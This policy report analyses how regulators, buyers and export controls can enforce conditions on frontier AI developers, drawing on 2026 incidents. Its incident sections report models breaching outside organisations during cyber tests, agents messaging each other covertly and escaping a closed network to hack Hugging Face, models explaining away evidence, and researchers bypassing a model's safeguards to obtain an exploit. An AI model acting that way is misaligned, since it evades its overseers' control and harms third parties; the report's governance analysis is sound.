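# When Outside Bodies Can Enforce Conditions on AI Developers That Lack the Institutions to Carry Them Out

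## What a condition needs in order to bind

Conditionality means attaching requirements to something that another party wants. The word comes from lending to governments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank offer a state loans or debt relief if it agrees to change its budget, its laws or the way its ministries work. Some lenders pay only after the change is made, while others pay first and review the results before paying again. Governments, auditors and large customers now deal in a similar way with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An external body, meaning an organisation outside the developer's chain of command, sets a condition and decides what the developer gains or loses by it. The developer's own staff then have to carry it out.

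A Californian law shows how a condition can fail to bind. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law's list of incidents, reproduced in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), includes a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that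 materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that a developer covered by the law keeps no log of what its models do inside the company, and that no employee has the authority to demand such records from the engineering teams. A model switches off part of the monitoring and hides the fact. An engineer notices a job behaving oddly, restarts it and takes no further action. The Act does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers, so each company has to decide in its own internal rules what counts as discovering an incident. This company has no such rules, so the fifteen-day reporting period may never start, and the Office of Emergency Services receives no report, just as it would if there had been no incident.

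That developer is invented, but a milder version of its trouble occurred in 2026 at a company with far better records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found out in July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic went looking only after its rival OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and turned up four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts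 to find four models*. The transcripts existed, so a late search could still find the incidents. Without them there would have been nothing to search. (It is doubtful that SB 53 required a report at all in this case, since its clause on loss of control applies only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury.)

### Four jobs

Making a condition work takes four separate jobs: observing what happens, judging it against the condition, imposing a consequence, and carrying the condition out. For a rule on incident reports, the jobs divide roughly as follows.

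| Job | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Learning that a model did something dangerous | The developer; sometimes victims, outside testers or a regulator with access |
| Judging | Deciding whether the event meets the legal definition | The developer first, then a regulator or court |
| Imposing a consequence | Opening a case, fining, ordering a correction | A regulator, an attorney general, a court, a customer who walks away |
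| Carrying out | Keeping logs, staffing a team to read them, filing on time, repairing the fault | The developer |

Outsiders have shown that they can do much of the first three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, caught Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own trials, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and fine them. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining those powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. By December the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic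 over the summer's incidents, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

Even here, outside bodies depend on the developer more than the table suggests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the two companies, among other things, how many incidents had happened. It also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on the providers' own declarations. A regulator can judge a report within days of receiving it, but it has much less to judge if the developer never wrote one.

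The fourth job almost has to be done inside the developer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, write that investigators reconstructing an incident need the exact version of the model and of the system around it, runtime settings such as the random seeds, and change logs for every new version. Someone has to save these before anything goes wrong, because an official who arrives afterwards cannot recreate them. Automatic monitoring is not enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the cases. A developer therefore needs staff who will report problems and a colleague responsible for hearing those reports.

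Officials and scholars broadly accept this division. Speaking to reporters about the break-ins, a Commission official stressed the need for monitoring "by the developers" (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). SB 53 adopts the division as a principle. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that trusts companies to devise and implement their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. This is a sensible way to use scarce knowledge, but it assumes that the company has people able to implement a condition. If it has none, the state can establish that the condition failed, say so in public and collect a million dollars, but the company still won't have a log.

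### Two levels of local institutions

The staff, rules and powers that carry out a condition are its local institutions, and they exist at two levels.

Some of the institutions needed to carry out a condition are inside the developer: a safety team, an internal audit function, a board that receives bad news, an incident log and a named person with the authority to make others fill it in. The invented developer above lacks all of them. Anthropic had a partial gap, since it kept the records but did not check them in time. In its earliest incident, the misconfiguration that left internet access open also involved Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic later promised to monitor transcripts more closely and check its partners' infrastructure more strictly.

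Some of the necessary institutions are outside the developer, and these can be missing too. They are a national regulator, courts, and a profession of trained auditors who can be disciplined. The AI Act gave EU member states until August 2025 to name a national enforcement authority. In November 2026, the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Ευρώπη* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had none, and that ten more governments had made only a provisional choice. This gap matters less for the largest model providers, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for the many other AI systems that national authorities oversee. But the AI Office is also thinly staffed, with 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

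Outside the EU, the surrounding level of governance often has fewer provisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogued provisions on general-purpose AI in countries other than the United States and China. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 78 are confirmed absences of a provision. Countries with more provisions overall did not always have more on incident reporting. Australia has 45 provisions and the United Kingdom 44, with two each on incident reporting, while Israel has eight, three of them on incident reporting.

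The audit profession is the least developed of the institutions that a binding condition needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. It proposes an accreditation programme for AI auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. California has begun to build similar institutions. One new law creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety, and another sets up a state registry of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Without such bodies, a developer that must be audited can decide for itself who counts as an auditor.

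### Binding and reported compliance

Here, a condition binds when it changes what the developer does. If it changes the developer's documents but not its conduct, it yields only reported compliance. Development scholars call the extreme case isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a working institution (the office, the policy, the organisation chart) without its function.

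Lawyers use "binding" differently, to mean having legal force, and a condition can be binding in one sense but not the other. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding law either, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Yet a developer that signs the Code and hires an incident team to follow it has changed its conduct. SB 53 has legal force, but a developer might satisfy its incident rule for years by not looking for incidents and so having none to report.

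In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that already monitors has little to lose from such a rule and its rivals may have more to lose. It is better evidence that a duty to report incidents does not include a duty to look for them. The European wording goes further. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of models that pose systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers must therefore keep a log, but somebody still has to check whether it exists and whether anyone reads it.

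SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the published rules by which it says it manages catastrophic risks. The last ground covers conduct as well as paperwork. A developer whose framework promises an incident team risks a fine if it never sets one up, and runs a further risk if it falsely claims to have one. But the developer writes the framework itself, so a vague one leaves less to breach. Penalizing the missing team or the false claim also depends on an outsider, or an employee willing to speak, knowing that the team doesn't exist.

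### Who sets conditions in December 2026

The EU applies the AI Act to every provider of general-purpose models on its market and places the heaviest duties on providers of the most advanced ones. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. In November, California's governor published recommendations for mandatory testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Congress has passed no federal frontier AI law, and California accuses the federal government of leaving companies to police themselves, though federal agencies can still attach terms when they buy AI systems or control exports. Customers and insurers can ask for audits before they sign. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research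 group that Anthropic has asked to review its incidents, have no power to punish a developer, but they can publish their findings or decline to vouch for it.

### The comparison with lenders

Few writers compare AI developers directly with borrowing governments. The closest attempt is a personal newsletter, okhodjaev's *The Colonial Pattern*, whose author worked at a bank in Uzbekistan in the 1990s and watched international lenders arrive with timetables for privatisation and price reform. In this account, the officials were capable and sincere, but their standards came from Washington and London and suited economies unlike Uzbekistan's. The essay is about the spread of AI rules between countries, so it applies to companies only by analogy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) uses a closer comparison, banks. It translates six mechanisms of Basel III, the international rules on bank capital,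 into requirements for AI developers, including safety buffers that tighten when capabilities jump. In *Global Governance*, Microsoft draws on contributors to a collection on the subject and concludes that it is more useful to ask which governance functions AI needs than which existing institution it resembles.

When each function is considered separately, the lender's case is the most useful of these. A lender can read a government's accounts, declare a target missed and withhold money, but it cannot collect the government's taxes or run its courts. Lenders also have a long and often discouraging record, which makes their case informative. Borrowing governments met only 10% of the IMF's rule-of-law benchmarks between 2019 and 2021, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Embracing and Enhancing IMF's Governance Conditionalities To Fight Corruption* (2024).

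The comparison between AI developers and borrowing countries is weakest on punishment. An attorney general can sue a company, a regulator can fine it, and a court can wind it up. No lender can close a country, and the most it can usually do is stop lending. The gap is narrower in practice than in law, because a government may hesitate to cripple a company it depends on or one that another country protects. Bloomberg notes that the planned EU cases could raise tensions with the United States. Even so, the threat of closing a company remains credible.

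A state is better able than a company to enforce a condition from within. Its judges can hold a ministry to a statute, and its voters can remove a government that ignores one. A reform that starts as a lender's condition can also gain domestic defenders. Nobody inside a company is as independent of the chief executive as a judge is of the government, and shareholders vote mostly with the value of their shares in mind. SB 53 partly makes up for this by forbidding retaliation against employees who disclose catastrophic risks and letting them sue if it happens. For anything stronger, a company has to rely on the courts and regulators of the state around it, so the strength of those institutions matters much more for a developer than for a borrowing government.

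Early IMF conditions were limited and reversible, and a government regained its freedom to spend once the programme ended (Phenomenal World, 2024). A statute such as SB 53 does not lapse when a loan is repaid, so a regulator can wait longer than a lender can, if it has the staff to use the time. The IMF typically sends specialists to a finance ministry that has too few of its own, whereas the AI Office has sent a few dozen evaluators to face companies that employ many of the people who understand the models best.

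## Telling unwillingness from incapacity

An external body needs to know why a developer would fail to meet the condition before it chooses a penalty or offers help. The hypothetical developer that keeps no log of its models' actions could have either of two reasons. Its managers may have compared the cost of a log with the likely fine and decided to go without, or they may want a log but employ nobody who can build one. In both cases, the regulator sees only that no report arrives. A larger fine might persuade managers who were counting on a small one, but it would not supply the missing engineers.

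### Two explanations for broken treaties

In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists debated whether governments break treaties because they are unwilling to comply or unable to. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose. More often, they thought, the wording is vague enough for a government to believe it is complying, or the government lacks the staff, knowledge or money to do what it promised. Industries also take years to change, so an early check will find breaches that are only delays.

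One example of incapacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. A group of experts investigated and found that most of the missing reports were from developing countries, most of which could not produce the figures without technical help. What scholars call the managerial school treats a missed obligation like this as a problem to manage, by clarifying the rule, sending help and making conduct easier to see.

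Chayes and Chayes also noticed that some promises are much harder to keep than others. Any government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and technical judgement. A chief executive who promises to monitor every model test is in a similar position, because research teams run the tests and have their own deadlines.

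Chayes and Chayes did not measure any of this. They thought nobody could verify how far states comply in general, and their working assumption was that states tend to comply, because it drew attention to remedies diplomats actually use.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but argued that this proved little. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in her district, which has cut rehearsals, with concerts in a district that has not. She counts few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that orchestras choose easier pieces when they rehearse less. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little of them.

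Downs and colleagues, who represent the enforcement school, define an agreement's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. By that measure even the Montreal Protocol looks shallow, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat. In their worked model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain for a while by breaking a deal to lower them. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on assumptions chosen for illustration, but the finding that deeper agreements need larger punishments does not.

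The real cases that Downs and colleagues discuss include rich fishing nations that could have monitored their fleets' catches but saw little reason to, because they expected others to overfish. Their oil tanker case is more complicated. An international limit on oil discharges had little success from 1954 to 1978, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal amount. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention, and it surely helped. But an inspector can also check for a tank far more easily than for a discharge in mid-ocean. Because the threat of detention and the easier inspections came in together, the managerial school can claim part of the success.

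The debate over whether unwillingness or incapacity is more common does little to help an outside body judge a single developer, but two of its arguments still apply. First, high compliance with a rule that asks developers to publish documents they would have written anyway is little evidence of whether they would accept a halt to a training run. Second, a poor environment ministry without chemists may have no way of getting them, while a developer with billions in revenue can usually hire. Much of a large developer's incapacity therefore results from earlier decisions about where to spend. The exceptions are skills that too few people have and knowledge that nobody has yet.

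### What a penalty can buy

A penalty makes a developer try only if trying saves more than it costs. Let a be the chance of meeting the condition without effort and b the chance with effort. Let s be the chance that a regulator punishes a failure, L the size of the penalty and C the cost of trying. A developer that makes no effort expects to lose (1 − a) × s × L. One that makes the effort expects to lose (1 − b) × s × L and also spends C. Subtracting one from the other, trying is worthwhile when

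(b − a) × s × L > C

Suppose a developer has $60 billion in yearly turnover. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), and 3% of this company's turnover is $1.8 billion. Suppose also that trying to meet a condition costs $50 million and that failing to meet it carries a 10% chance of a fine.

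| Developer | Chance of success without and with effort | Penalty | Value of trying | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the staff | 20% and 80% | $1.8 billion | $108 million | Yes |
| Lacks the staff | 20% and 40% | $1.8 billion | $36 million | No |
| Has the staff | 20% and 80% | $1 million | $60,000 | No |
| Lacks the staff | 20% and 40% | $1 million | $20,000 | No |

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. That is too little to make a $50 million effort worthwhile, even if effort guaranteed success and every failure drew a fine. Fines could justify the effort only if the state can count one failure as many hundreds of violations.

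For the understaffed developer, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to make trying worthwhile, which is over the European limit. If the law allowed a $3 billion fine, the developer would spend its $50 million and succeed somewhat more often, but it would still fail three times in five. Help would do more, even at the existing fine. Raising the developer's chance of success with effort from 40% to 48% is just enough to make trying worthwhile, and raising it to 80% cuts the failure rate from three in five to one in five.

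A fine can also lead a developer to build capacity, given time. If spending another $40 million on recruitment over a year would raise the understaffed developer's chance to 80%, the whole effort would cost $90 million and be worth $108 million, so a rational manager would start hiring. A deadline next month would leave no time for that. This is a reason to take the managerial school's point about delay seriously even when the company is rich.

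Managers act on the fine they expect, and 3% is only the maximum. Even the well-staffed developer stops trying if it expects a fine below about $830 million. The chance of punishment matters just as much. If managers put it at 4% instead of 10%, trying is worth $43 million to the well-staffed developer, which is less than it costs. They might well put it that low, given how few people the AI Office has. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different law.

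Duties to report incidents add a difficulty, because a developer's efforts to comply also make its failures easier to detect. Suppose the regulator has a 2% chance of catching a failure if the developer keeps no logs and a 10% chance if it does. Without logs, the well-staffed developer fails 80% of the time and expects to lose $28.8 million. With logs, it fails only 20% of the time but expects to lose $36 million, plus the cost of the logs. The penalty therefore gives the developer a reason not to keep logs.

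A regulator that could see effort might punish only the developers that made none. Under that rule, the understaffed developer saves $144 million by trying, which makes the effort worthwhile. But it also has a reason to fake the effort by setting up an office and a policy that do nothing.

In the formula, L should include lost customers and departing staff as well as fines, and C should include delay. Chayes and Chayes would object to the formula itself, because they think organisations rarely recalculate costs and benefits and mostly follow their routines. That is a fair description of many companies, and it suggests that a developer may go on neglecting a log long after the benefits of keeping one exceed the costs, simply because nobody has compared the two.

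### The summer of 2026

That summer's incidents, in which models reached outside systems during tests of their hacking ability, are a rare chance to try the diagnosis on real developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what had gone wrong inside their companies.

OpenAI had warnings for about two months before its agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. According to its technical report, published in August, agents in its research environment were leaving one another messages in an internal software store in May and had got onto the internet from a supposedly closed system. OpenAI says an internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the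 software store. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI did not at first know who had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, and found evidence on 20 July that its own models were the intruders.

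Part of this was a failure of capacity that money alone would not fix. Some employees knew that agents were sending one another messages, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand this or how much it mattered. The company has since promised to define clearly which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may halt a test. Alerts are of little use until a developer has settled all three. OpenAI already had a public governance framework that covered incident response, so a regulator reading its documents in June would have found the subject addressed.

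Other parts look more like a choice. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It reports that those safeguards would have detected the break-in as unsafe. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to remove filters that limit it, but a much weaker reason to stop monitoring it. OpenAI had the means to monitor the models, though TechSpot reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. Yet on 21 July, two days after the decisive alert, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". If two days were enough to do this, OpenAI could have done it in June.

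This is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI called the event unprecedented, and managers will put a low probability on something they have never seen happen. Some security specialists are less forgiving. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams points out that the security team knew the agents were exploiting the software store and still added too little monitoring, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". The evidence for the weeks before July also comes from OpenAI itself, since the outside researchers it invited, METR and Redwood Research, examined only 7 to 13 July.

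Anthropic's failure began with a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, which led Anthropic to tell its models that they had no internet access when they did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says that neither side knew, and that nobody had properly tested the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests, or read the transcripts thoroughly enough afterwards. Each organisation could have caught the gap that the other left.

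The most telling detail is that Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It could have searched its records just as fast in the spring, but nobody had the job of doing so. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that at the end of August the company moved 150 of its existing product engineers to work mainly on security. That points to priorities more than to incapacity, though the decision to search was voluntary, and a less willing company would have left the transcripts alone.

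Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. By 31 August it blamed both operational security and two alignment problems: models explained away the evidence, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, which CyberScoop summarises as a failure of alignment as much as of security. An external body that had acted on Anthropic's July account would have asked for better checks on suppliers and ignored the models.

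Incapacity in the strict sense arises in alignment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had rewarded agents in some training runs for getting round obstacles in ways it never intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen, but that some still slip through. Anthropic calls reliably detecting the worst behaviour before release "unsettled science". A fine cannot make a developer use knowledge that nobody has, but it can push the developer to take precautions that work without it, such as cutting the connection to the internet and checking that it is cut, or stopping tests until the checks are in place. Anthropic did pause outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own hacking tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized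 actions* (2026).

The rules are also unclear. The AI Act exempts research activities, and these were research tests, but Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company lawyer could honestly have advised in June that the Act did not cover the test environment.

### Questions for the diagnostician

If the developer's lawyers and engineers, asked separately, disagree about what a condition requires, the external body should rewrite the condition before drawing conclusions about anyone's motives. Once the condition is clear, the useful evidence is mostly what the developer does elsewhere and what it did when something changed.

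| Question | Sign of unwillingness | Sign of incapacity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer already do this somewhere? | It monitors its products and leaves its tests unwatched | It does not do it anywhere |
| What became of earlier warnings? | People with authority read them and carried on | They stopped with staff who had no authority or did not know whom to tell |
| Do comparable developers manage it? | Most do | None does, including those with most to gain |
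| Where do the people and money go? | Nobody has funded the posts, or their holders now work on products | Funded posts stay empty |
| How fast did the gap close once the stakes rose? | Within days | It stays open despite money and attention |
| How does the developer answer an offer of help? | It delays, or refuses access | It accepts and gives the helpers authority |

Managers' explanations are weaker evidence than budgets, vacancy lists and the dates on internal messages, which are harder to fake after the fact. A company facing a fine has reason to plead incapacity because it sounds more innocent than unwillingness, but the same company has reason to hide incapacity from its customers. Internal auditors, if the company has any, will know which records to ask for, as will engineers who raised warnings.

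When comparable developers fail in the same way, the cause may be either incapacity or unwillingness. Axios notes that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Perhaps nobody knew how to contain such models, or perhaps all three companies were racing to release them and none wanted to be the one that slowed down. How fast each company closed the gap helps to distinguish these explanations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls quickly.

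A company will often be unwilling to carry out one step and unable to carry out another, so outside bodies should assess each step separately. OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the warning when they let the test continue on 27 June, which looks like a choice. But the company had not settled which kinds of model behaviour called for a halt, or who could order one. A fine for that decision would mostly have taught the staff to stop more tests. Written criteria for halting a test and a named person with the power to halt it would have dealt with the cause, and outside bodies could then penalise the company for ignoring either.

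## What an outside body can grant or withhold

A regulator that wants a developer to decide who may halt a test needs some hold over that developer. Leverage is anything the developer wants and the external body can grant or withhold, such as permission to sell, a government contract or a supply of computing power. Its strength depends on what the developer could get elsewhere. Suppose a cloud company rents out computing power that is worth $1 billion a year to a developer after the rent. In return it demands that the developer monitor every test, which would cost $150 million. A rival's slower machines are worth only $900 million, but the rival demands nothing. By switching, the developer loses $100 million and saves $150 million, so it switches. If V is the value of the benefit, W the value of the best alternative that comes without the condition, and C the cost of complying, the condition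 holds only when

V − W > C

The rival's offer could be worse than the original, as long as the shortfall was smaller than the burden of meeting the condition.

The outside body must also be willing to accept the consequences of withholding what it controls. In 2026, a panel of US agencies approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A developer that expects such hesitation will take the threat less seriously.

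### Access to a market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a large developer more than a fine. In December 2026 the Commission was still preparing its cases over the summer's incidents, so the better evidence comes from a smaller authority, Italy's data protection regulator (the Garante). At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their data used in training.

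The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its main models, so anyone in Italy could still download and run them.

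Both orders took effect within days. OpenAI complied because it wanted customers in Italy and the rest of Europe, while DeepSeek had little to lose. A developer would lose much more by leaving the whole EU than by leaving Italy, but a withdrawal order would also take the model away from European companies that had built products on it.

### Export controls

The US Commerce Department moved even faster in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The company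 reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that two weeks later the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the order.

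Anthropic changed its conduct in return. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. One would expect this response when an outside body has leverage over a developer that already has the capacity to comply. Anthropic had specialists in this kind of safeguard and had doubled their number before the launch, and a developer without them would have lost its product for longer.

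As an American company, Anthropic could not escape American export law by finding a friendlier customer. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about the government's power to switch off its models at will.

The department issued the order quickly, but the under-secretary who runs export controls told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis was also thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The department could have put the models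 on its list of controlled items, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this is unlikely because the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created the category for model weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, while Anthropic negotiated.

The order may also have removed little danger. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including several of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales.

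The order also put pressure on developers to comply with requests that had no legal force. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that developers probably thought resisting would be worse for them than complying. The government has published neither the agreement with Anthropic nor the criteria for its later reviews of models, so the next developer can't tell which precautions would keep it from losing its product.

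### Government contracts

Buyers have a simpler power, since they can take their money elsewhere. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Unlike most conditions in this report, the Pentagon's called for the developer to drop a restriction.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let the government keep its contractors from using Claude too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* put the possible loss of revenue in the billions. Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

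On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for criticising the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as finding this inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in that case covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the one in the California case concerns an "adversary". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge did not think that honestly enforcing restrictions made a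 contractor that kind of risk.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but contractors need not remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The order to all federal agencies remains blocked, and companies can use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

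The Pentagon did Anthropic real harm, but eight months later the company was still in court rather than accepting the term. It had many other customers, and keeping the two limits mattered to it. The Pentagon meanwhile faced litigation and trouble with a tool it was still using. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes a wider harm, that suppliers may now fear blacklisting over an ordinary contract dispute. A buyer avoids much of this by putting its safety terms in the tender, before it depends on the product and while several developers are still competing for the work.

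### Computing power and the companies that rent it

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and many developers rent them from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these providers as intermediaries. Providers would secure the models they host, keep records of large customers, help verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. Providers already meter chip use for billing, so they have records that a developer without a log lacks, and they could substitute for one of its missing institutions.

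The intermediary can tell that a customer is using enough chips to train a very large model, but usually not what the model does or whether anyone is reading the test transcripts. Some developers own their data centres, and Google rents to others while building its own models. Large providers also invest in the developers they supply, which makes cutting them off expensive.

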